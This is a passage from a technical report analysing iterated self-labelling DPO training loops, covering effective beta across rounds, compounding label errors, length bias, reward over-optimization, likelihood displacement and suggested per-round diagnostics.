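$$\beta\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\frac{p_t(y\mid x)}{p_{t-1}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Apart from rescaling, each round therefore multiplies the probabilities by the same factors as the round before. Ordinary DPO multiplied them by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $t$ rounds

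$$p_t(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(t\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The policy after $t$ rounds is the optimal policy for the same reward with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/t$. This is an instance of the scaling rule from Lamparth and colleagues, with the reward multiplied by $t$. Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ have the same effect as one DPO run at $\beta=0.033$.

The table continues the example with three responses, where B is the best and C the worst. Its last column is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, which is the objective the first DPO run was meant to maximize.

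| Round | A | B | C | Effective beta | Average true reward | KL from reference | Objective at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | none | 0.0069 | 0 | 0.0069 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.1 | 0.0289 | 0.106 | 0.0182 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.686 | 0.029 | 0.05 | 0.0456 | 0.351 | 0.0104 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.821 | 0.009 | 0.033 | 0.0563 | 0.615 | −0.0052 |

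The true reward keeps rising, but the original objective falls after round 1 because the first DPO run had already maximized it. By round 3, the objective is lower than it was for the untrained reference model. Under these conditions, extra rounds make sense only if the original beta was too high.

If beta changes between rounds, and each scoring step uses the beta from the latest training run, the reciprocals add up:

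$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{effective}}}=\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{\beta_t}$$

If beta doubles every round, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, the effective beta is 0.057 after three rounds and never falls below 0.05, no matter how many rounds follow.

### Fixed and moving reference models

Other combinations of reference models give very different results. In each case the policy has the form $p_0\exp(a\,r/\beta)$, and only the multiplier $a$ differs. "Current" below means the model that wrote the responses, and "previous" means the model before it.

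| Reference for scoring | Reference for training | Multiplier after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | Current | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Original | Current | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Original | Original | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Previous | Original | 1, 1, 0, −1 |

When scoring always uses the original model as the reference, the score contains everything learned so far. Training from the current model then adds all of it again, so the multiplier doubles. By round 4, B's probability is 0.994, compared with 0.904 under DICE's scheme.

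When both steps use the original model, training reproduces the current policy and nothing changes. Scoring by only the most recent change while training from the original model is worse. Round 2 changes nothing, so every soft label in round 3 is 50% and the policy returns to the original model. In round 4, the scores count this return as an improvement, which reverses the ranking. This could happen by accident if the training code kept a fixed reference while the scoring script used the two latest checkpoints.

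Papers do not always make clear which reference model they use for scoring and which for training. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, describe a self-labelling loop that always scores against the initial model. In their algorithm, they write the training loss in terms of the current model, which suggests the doubling scheme. But they also name the initial model as their reference policy, and their general framework uses a single reference for scoring and training. If the initial model is the reference for both, soft labels would change nothing. Anyone who reimplements such a method should check in the code which reference each step uses.

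Under ideal conditions, the choice of scoring reference should not affect hard labels, because positive multiples of the same reward rank every pair the same way. But Kim and colleagues got a better result when they scored against the original model than against the previous one. The difference must come from estimation error or chance. One plausible cause is that a single round changes the log-probabilities only slightly, so noise makes up more of the score when the previous model is the reference.

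### How an early mistake grows

The calculation does not depend on the reward being correct. Suppose the first DPO run had swapped the rewards of B and C. With DICE's reference models, the loop would produce the following policies.

| Round | A | B (best) | C (worst) | Average true reward | Chance that 16 samples include B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.143 | 0.381 | −0.017 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.364 | 0.055 | 0.582 | −0.037 | 59% |
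| 3 | 0.234 | 0.018 | 0.749 | −0.051 | 25% |

C's odds against A double in each round, just as B's did in the correct run. After round 1, A is still the most likely response, so someone who looked only at the model's top answer would miss the mistake. The soft labels don't reveal it either, because their confidence is the same in every round.

The last column shows why outside labels help most when they come early. By round 3, 16 samples would usually not include the best response, so even a perfect judge could not reward it.

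A real policy ranks responses correctly on some prompts and incorrectly on others, and the loop reinforces both kinds of ranking. If 70% of prompts followed the correct run and 30% the faulty one, the average true reward would rise from 0.015 in round 1 to 0.024 in round 3, even though quality would get steadily worse on the other 30%.

Quality can also rise and then fall on a single prompt. Suppose the reference model gives a mediocre response a probability of 0.6, a good one 0.399 and a bad one 0.001. Suppose also that the bad response has the highest score, and that each round multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2 and 4 respectively before rescaling. The probability of the good response peaks at 0.89 in round 5. By round 10 it has fallen to 0.28, and that of the bad response has risen to 0.72.

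### Hard labels, finite data and shared weights

DICE and most similar loops use hard labels, which discard the size of the score difference. In the original example, a soft label assigns B a 51.7% probability of beating A, while a hard label assigns 100%. With unlimited data, no finite gap would minimize the loss on such a pair, so a fully expressive policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response in the first self-labelled round. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps limit the change, so $\beta/t$ no longer measures how much the loop has sharpened the policy, although the direction of the change stays the same.

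Hard labels also remove the standstill that occurs when scoring and training share the original reference, because training can always widen the gaps further. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges in this setting, though it can converge on wrong labels.

Finite data matters even more. Under ideal conditions, another round of DPO on the old pairs with the current model as reference would also multiply the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so it should match a round of self-labelling at the same $\beta$. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, however, DICE did much better than a second round on the old pairs. The ideal calculation explains the effect of the reference models, but it doesn't predict how much a loop will gain from fresh samples.

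Shared weights can let the loop do more than sharpen the policy's existing preferences. A policy that fitted every self-assigned soft label exactly would keep all its original rankings, so it could correct a mistake only by failing to fit some labels. A real network often fails to fit some because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose the labels favour answers that state their assumptions on 70% of prompts and, purely because of noise, disfavour them on the rest. The network may learn to favour such answers on every prompt, which would correct many of the noisy labels. Hard labels could help here, because a few large, mistaken scores would count no more than any others. But learning the common pattern also spreads a bias that appears on most prompts to the rest.

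### Sharpening toward likely responses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a general account of how a model could improve without outside feedback. Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. A model can quickly compute the probability of any given response, but finding its most likely response may require searching an enormous number of candidates. Training the model to produce that response directly, which they call sharpening, avoids this search.

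Their main theoretical example uses the log-probability of a response under the base model as the reward. The optimal policy under the usual KL penalty is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 11. Applying it to the reference model in the three-response example raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.996, although B is better. Huang and colleagues state that this choice assumes the most likely response is a useful one.

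DPO's implicit reward, a log-ratio, sharpens the model toward the response whose probability preference training raised the most, which may not be the most probable response. Neither this reward nor log-probability is safer in every case. After the correct DPO run, both are highest for B. After the faulty run, log-probability is highest for A, which is mediocre, and the log-ratio is highest for C, which is the worst. In the untrained reference model, log-probability is highest for A and the log-ratio is the same for every response.

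Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. It also often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. But drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was weak or because the selection favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

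They also trained models on the selected responses for one round. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding for Phi-3.5-Mini and by 9% for Mistral-7B, though the Mistral-7B figure has a large uncertainty. They reported results from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to repeated updates. In its main theoretical case, a response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority of the model's samples and 0 otherwise, and the current model is the reference. Full optimization multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ in each round. At $\beta=1$, a majority answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, 83% and 93% after one, two and three rounds. If the majority never changes, the policy converges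 on that answer whether or not it is correct. Real training moves more slowly because it takes only one gradient step per round.

To see how often sharpening corrects a mistake, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability per token. Training corrected the greedy answer on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already gave.

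A second experiment gives some evidence that the effects can generalize. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The answers to two unseen problems still went from wrong to right, but these were the same two problems that had improved in the first experiment, where the highest-reward response was usually correct. This suggests that a general tendency to sharpen can spread between problems and help where the model's confidence already favours the correct answer. The experiment used two favourable test problems and a different reward, so it is weak evidence of how often a DPO loop would do the same.

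### What *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a formal guarantee for repeated rounds. Its reward is the plain log-probability under the current model, $r_t=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and its training reference is also the current model. The central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response. A model that always gives its top response a probability of 0.5 has a condition number of 2. The number grows quickly with length. If the top response has 200 tokens and each has probability 0.9, it is about 1.4 billion.

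The paper first gives a lower bound for a single round. For the hardest problems, after training on $n$ samples, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its top response a probability of at most one half is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training could choose from. The threshold of one half matters because greedy decoding is certain to find a response with a higher probability than that. The bound closely follows one by Huang and colleagues, in which $\kappa_0$ appears as the coverage coefficient.

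As worded, the bound cannot hold for every algorithm, because a program that ignored the data and always wrote the same sentence would give its own top response probability 1. The proof concerns the probability that the new model gives to the *starting* model's top response, and the argument makes sense for that event. It shows that one round may fail to find that response.

The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

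$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives to its top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two responses. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the term containing $\kappa_0$ decays exponentially with the number of rounds. According to the paper, repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

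The definitions do not support such a strong conclusion. Because $c$ covers every round, including the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the constant term, and repetition can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. A weak start still affects the result through $c$. The paper also gives a number of rounds that is enough to remove the effect of the start. This number is proportional to $\log(c\kappa_0)$, which is zero or negative because $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1.

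The bound is also too loose to be informative for long responses. With $n=10{,}000$ and the 200-token response above, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is about 376, while a share of prompts cannot exceed 1. The paper derives the guarantee for linear softmax models and leaves full Transformers as an open problem.

The paper uses $\beta$ inconsistently. Its training objective puts $1/\beta$ in front of the KL penalty, but its loss function and proof use the ordinary convention, which puts $\beta$ there. Only the ordinary convention fits the theorem, which requires $\beta$ to be at most of the order $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.01 for 10,000 samples. Under that convention, a $\beta$ of 0.01 makes the penalty very weak, and one ideal round raises the probabilities to the power 101. Under the other convention, the power would be 1.01 and the policy would barely change.

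The theorem's most important limit is that it measures confidence in the model's own top response, not correctness. In the faulty run above, the condition number improves from 2.10 to 1.72 to 1.34 as the worst response comes to dominate. Raising probabilities to a power also never changes their order, so under ideal conditions the starting model's top response stays on top in every round. The paper calls the early rounds self-correction, but they correct low confidence rather than wrong responses. The theorem also does not apply directly to DICE, because its reward is the log-probability and DICE uses the log-ratio.

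### When to stop

None of these results shows how many rounds are safe, but they rule out stopping rules based on the loop's own signals, because a loop can become more confident and agree more with its own labels while it gets worse. He and colleagues found that the majority-vote reward kept rising during training after accuracy on mathematics tests had begun to fall.

The number of rounds is better treated as a setting, like beta, and chosen with outside labels. After each round, the new and previous models should answer the same held-out prompts, and an independent judge should compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. When the new model no longer wins by more than sampling error, the loop should stop and keep the previous checkpoint. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 800 comparisons, and detecting 53% takes about 2,200. Checking win rates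 by type of prompt is also useful, because a rising average can hide losses concentrated in a few types.

Based on the calculation of effective beta, one can check whether a three-round loop learned anything new by running DPO once on the original pairs at a third of the beta. If this single run does as well, the extra rounds probably did little more than weaken the KL penalty, and lowering beta would have taken less compute.

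## Detecting length bias and over-optimization

Length bias is the easiest bias to measure in a self-labelling loop because counting tokens requires no judge. It is hard to avoid because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

### Why long responses score higher

A small average advantage per token adds up over a long response. If the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference model's by 0.02 per token, a 200-token response has a log-ratio of 4 and a 400-token response has a log-ratio of 8. At $\beta=0.1$, the longer response's implicit reward is 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 60% probability of being preferred.

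The average per-token log-ratio tends to be positive when the policy wrote the response. The expected log-ratio of a token sampled from the policy is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at that position, which is never negative. Longer responses therefore tend to contain more positive log-ratios. Text from other sources doesn't have this tendency, because its log-ratios can just as easily be negative.

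Lamparth and colleagues note that in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), length correlated only weakly with DPO's implicit reward on preference data like the training data, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. A test on held-out pairs from the original dataset can therefore miss a length bias that affects the labels generated during self-training.

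### How a gap of three tokens can double the length

Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on two human-labelled datasets. Chosen responses averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2 in the summaries of Reddit posts, and 79.6 and 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller values of beta gave longer answers.

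A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose response lengths follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, in both the dataset and the reference model's output, and the reward includes a small bonus $c$ for each token. Under Bradley–Terry, chosen responses are then about $cs^2$ tokens longer than rejected ones. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of an $n$-token response by $\exp(cn/\beta)$, which raises the average length by $cs^2/\beta$. Therefore

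$$\text{increase in average length}\approx\frac{\text{length gap in the data}}{\beta}$$

For the summaries, the gap of 2.7 tokens gives a length increase of 5 tokens at $\beta=0.5$, 27 at $\beta=0.1$ and 54 at $\beta=0.05$. For the dialogues, the increases are 8, 39 and 78 tokens. The summaries start at about 37 tokens and the dialogues at about 78, so the objective itself favours roughly doubling the length when $\beta$ is small.

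Self-labelling adds to this growth. In the ideal case, where repeated rounds act like lowering $\beta$, the summaries would be 27, 54 and 81 tokens longer after one, two and three rounds at $\beta=0.1$. Selecting the best and worst of 16 samples speeds this up. Even if the score correlates with length only as strongly as the human labels did, the length gap between the two is about 3.1 times as large as when random pairs are labelled, or 8.5 tokens instead of 2.7. DICE counteracts this by applying a length penalty when it assigns the labels.

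### Penalizing length in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues put the penalty in the training loss instead. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and repeat the DPO derivation. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

If the chosen response is longer, the penalty terms make the pair look easier and reduce its effect on training. For a pair with an implicit reward gap of 0.5 and $\alpha=0.01$, the weight in the gradient is 0.38 without the penalty. With the penalty, it is 0.31 if the chosen response is 30 tokens longer and 0.45 if it is 30 tokens shorter.

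At the optimum, the implicit reward of a model trained this way equals the true reward minus $\alpha|y|$, apart from the usual offset. Labels based on the implicit reward therefore already include a length penalty, so anyone who adds another should fit it to the new scores.

The penalty brought response lengths much closer to those of the starting model. Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalized models with $\beta=0.5$, and GPT-4 judged their win rates to be higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. But this comparison changes both $\beta$ and the penalty. With $\beta$ held at 0.05, Lamparth and colleagues put the win rate on summaries at about 0.56 without the penalty and 0.45 or 0.44 with it. Park and colleagues call their differences at equal $\beta$ statistically insignificant, but with 256 samples per model, a drop of 0.11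 is about 2.5 standard errors. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain part of the drop.

The penalty also left much of the length bias in the implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues found that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in this reward on the policies' own samples in 11 of 12 penalized settings. Anyone using this loss in a self-training loop should therefore still check the labels for length bias.

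*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes likelihood, so that a preference for verbosity counts less. It reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter, especially on reasoning.

### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

Over-optimization means training so hard on an imperfect reward that true quality falls. Researchers first studied it with explicit reward models, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a fixed margin. They ran each method with seven values of beta and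 used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. The 1B model drifted furthest and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more resistant to over-optimization, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline. At the same beta, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than the other two methods.

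At 6.9B, most runs with a small beta reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. A self-training loop can therefore over-optimize within one round, and comparing only the final models of successive rounds would miss a better checkpoint from earlier in a round.

The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula first developed for explicit reward models:

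$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setup. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a curve that rises and then falls than for this exact formula.

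The usual training statistics did not show where the win rate peaked. Among models of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs nor the training loss was clearly related to the win rate.

Length explains only part of over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added Park's length penalty to the 2.8B model, it still over-optimized, perhaps more severely. They also found that length explained more of the variation in log-ratios on a model's own samples when the model was weaker or had moved less from the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to move from the reference, relies more on simple features. If so, the log-ratio between models from successive rounds could be especially sensitive to length, because those models differ only slightly.

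#### Why DPO can overshoot

A preference dataset covers a tiny share of possible responses, and the DPO loss leaves the rest almost unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the dataset compares the first two twice and each is preferred once. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever the first two remain equally likely. The policies (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) therefore have the same loss, although the second policy produces the third response, which is not in the dataset, 98% of the time.

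Under the second policy, the unjudged response also has the highest implicit reward. Its log-ratio is 1.08, compared with −3.51 for the other two. A self-training loop would sample this response often and mark it as chosen, so new samples would not correct the error without an outside label.

The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training pair.

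#### What later work adds

These experiments used small models from 2023, with fewer runs on Gemma-2-2B and on dialogue data. The size trend suggests that larger models tolerate more training, but the study tested none above 6.9B.

Lamparth and colleagues review later results, including a study that found the best beta depends strongly on how reliable the feedback is. When labels are unreliable, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization also stops the model from correcting earlier mistakes. Self-labelling faces this trade-off whenever its labels are unreliable.

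Another study trained ten explicit reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 when the reward model selected among samples and 0.61 when it guided reinforcement learning. So when reward models differ widely in quality, accuracy is more informative than the DPO results alone suggest. But reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of substantially different quality.

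### Likelihood displacement

As in the Olmo 1B run that Lambert describes, DPO can reduce its loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. For example, with $\beta=0.1$:

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
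| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training | −46 | −60 | 1.2 | 0.26 |

The margin has risen and the loss has fallen, but the chosen response is now about 400 times less probable. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may be better or worse, so a rising margin is not evidence that the model has improved.

To see which answers gain probability when the preferred one loses it, Razin and colleagues trained three models on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. Because each run used only one prompt and one-word answers, neither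 conflicts between examples nor long responses can explain why the preferred answers lost probability.

Their explanation is that training moves the model's hidden representation in the direction that separates the two answers. If the answers are similar, that direction may have little to do with their shared meaning. Suppose that "No", "Never" and "Yes" have output vectors (−3, 1), (−4, −1) and (3, 1), where the first coordinate runs from disagreement to agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden representation in the direction (1, 2). A step of 0.3 times this vector changes the logit of "No" by −0.3, "Never" by −1.8 and "Yes" by 1.5.

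| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.74 |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.56 |

"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves toward "Yes". "Yes" would then have the highest log-ratio, so the next round of self-labelling would rank it first.

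#### Training on similar responses from one model

The danger is greatest when the two responses in a pair are similar, which is common when the same model generates both. Razin and colleagues tested this with unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, for which each model generated two responses per prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above other responses, and a separate reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

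DPO on these pairs was supposed to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. The experiment shows that fresh samples can cause this failure even when an outside judge, rather than an implicit reward, labels them. Choosing the best and worst of 16 responses may give more distinct pairs, but it does not help much if all 16 are refusals.

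Razin and colleagues propose a score for finding risky pairs before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden representations over the positions of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means a greater risk of displacement. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more for groups with higher scores. Neither the edit distance between the responses nor the similarity of their final representations predicted the effect.

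Keeping only the 5% of SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, though filtering raised the refusal rate more.

Without length normalization, pairs with a longer rejected response tend to have high CHES scores. A length penalty makes such pairs more common, so it could increase displacement while correcting length bias, which is a reason to track both.

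#### When a falling log-probability is normal

Some decline in log-probability is expected. For responses sampled from the model at the start of a round, the average change in log-probability is minus the KL divergence from the starting model to the new one, so it cannot be positive. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar argument for reference models fine-tuned on the chosen responses. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less probable, and fell only after their probability had dropped further.

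Random samples from the starting model provide a useful baseline for judging a drop in the chosen responses' log-probability. If the chosen responses lose less log-probability than these samples, training still favours them relative to the model's usual output. If they lose more, probability is moving to other responses, and someone should read what the trained model writes.

### How a length penalty can move the bias elsewhere

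Lamparth and colleagues study the effects of correcting a single bias in a reward. They use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where the correction fixes that bias but shifts optimization toward another misleading feature, without improving true quality.

Length is a likely source of such shifts because it is tied to other features. Models can write longer answers when they are uncertain because they add qualifications, so penalizing length may remove useful caution, which reward models already tend to score below confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 model responses to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery too, although this correlation does not show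 that it would.

#### The experiment with a length penalty

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with an explicit reward model and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The researchers subtracted $\lambda$ points of reward for every 100 tokens and ran four random seeds at each of three settings.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
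|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but at $\lambda=8$, free-form accuracy fell by 15 points while the model became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The results at $\lambda=4$ show the same pattern but are borderline statistically significant. A multiple-choice test would have shown no harm.

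The experiment gives stronger evidence of the harm than of its cause. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the rise. The estimate of the accuracy loss is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at $\lambda=8$, and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

A second experiment shows how an average can hide a length bias. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval responses, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, but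 all five favoured longer ones on school mathematics problems.

DICE's penalty search compares lengths within each prompt, which avoids part of this problem, but it balances only the average over prompts. Long responses could be preferred on mathematics prompts and short ones on advice prompts while the average length gap remained zero.

#### What the theory implies for DPO

Lamparth and colleagues extend their theory to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the imperfect reward to be corrected, but they ran no experiments with DPO-type rewards.

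A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose all features of a response follow a joint normal distribution under the reference model, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing a weight of $g$ on length changes the average of any other feature $f$ under the optimal policy by

$$\Delta f=-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},f)$$

The same formula applies to true quality. The correction raises quality if longer responses from the reference model tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. The covariance between length and quality depends on the reference model, so the same correction can help one model and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test pairs can always distinguish these cases, even if the true rewards of those pairs are known. Comparing the policies' outputs with and without the correction can distinguish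 them.

This result applies directly to penalties that change the implicit reward before labelling, such as DICE's. DICE then trains on hard labels, so the formula does not predict the size of the effect. The proof does not apply directly to penalties inside the loss, such as Park's, but the same before-and-after comparison can still be used. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, including Park's, and found that none was reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

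A length penalty is still worth using, since DICE gained much less without one. But equal lengths are not enough to show that it worked. Both the penalty and its side effects need checking again in every round, because the reference model changes.

### What to log in each round

Four groups of measurements cover these faults:

- **Length.** Record the average length of the chosen response minus the rejected one, overall and by type of prompt. Also record the length of new responses to a fixed set of held-out prompts.
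- **Log-probabilities.** Track the chosen and rejected responses separately, along with random samples from the model at the start of the round. The margin alone hides displacement.
- **KL divergence.** Average the log-ratio over new samples from the current policy, against both the start-of-round model and the original reference. Divide by the number of tokens as well, because longer responses raise the total even if the divergence per token stays the same.
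- **Outside quality.** Have an independent judge compare checkpoints from within the round with the starting model. Add a free-form factual test, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, stated confidence, and how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects.

The following patterns suggest where to look, though none is proof of a fault on its own.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Next step |
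|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses are much longer than rejected ones | The labels favour length | Refit the length penalty before training |
| The average length gap is near zero, but large gaps in opposite directions appear across prompt types | One penalty does not suit all prompts | Fit separate penalties or balance the pairs within each type |
| The length gap is near zero, but new responses keep getting longer | Training is adding length that the labels do not explain | Compare quality at equal length and try a larger beta |
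| The margin rises, but chosen responses lose more log-probability than random samples | Likelihood displacement | Read new outputs and remove pairs with very similar responses |
| KL divergence keeps rising after outside quality has peaked | Over-optimization | Return to the best checkpoint and use fewer steps or a larger beta |
| Responses get shorter, but factual accuracy falls or confidence rises | Bias substitution or too strong a penalty | Repeat the round with a smaller penalty |

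For the last pattern, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing several fractions of the original length penalty. If a smaller penalty improves quality over no penalty, the original was too strong. If none does, length probably contained useful information about quality, and the loop needs a better way to judge it.

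## Detecting and limiting errors that compound across rounds

A self-labelling loop has to label one response as preferred and another as rejected for every prompt, even when the sampled responses are about equally good. The score difference in such a pair is mostly noise, but DPO treats it as a preference, and the trained model then scores the responses for the next round. Several methods try to weaken this cycle without new human labels, most of them by checking whether two of the model's own scores agree.

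### How an arbitrary label becomes a preference

Suppose two answers are equally good but their log-ratios differ by 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$, the implied probability that the first is better is $\sigma(0.02)=0.505$. At the start of a round, the gradient on a pair is proportional to the label minus 0.5, so a hard label of 1 produces a gradient a hundred times as large as a soft label of 0.505 (0.5 versus 0.005). If training widens the log-ratio gap to 10, the implied probability rises to $\sigma(1)=0.73$, a fairly clear preference between two equally good answers.

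The next round samples new responses, so the damage depends on which features the model learned to favour. If the preferred response in a near-tie used bullet points and the other didn't, training makes bullet points slightly more probable and raises the scores of other responses that have them. Over thousands of near-ties, these chance effects mostly cancel out, unless the score slightly favours one feature. If responses with bullet points win 55% of the near-ties, hard labels push the model toward bullet points a tenth as strongly as if they had won every time. The next model then favours bullet points more, and the error multiplies with each round, as in the ideal calculation for repeated rounds.

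### Comparing each ranking with the previous model's

Wang and colleagues' method, CREAM, assumes that an arbitrary preference should be unstable. If two responses are equally good, random variation in training should sometimes reverse their ranking from one round to the next, while a ranking that reflects a real difference in quality should persist.

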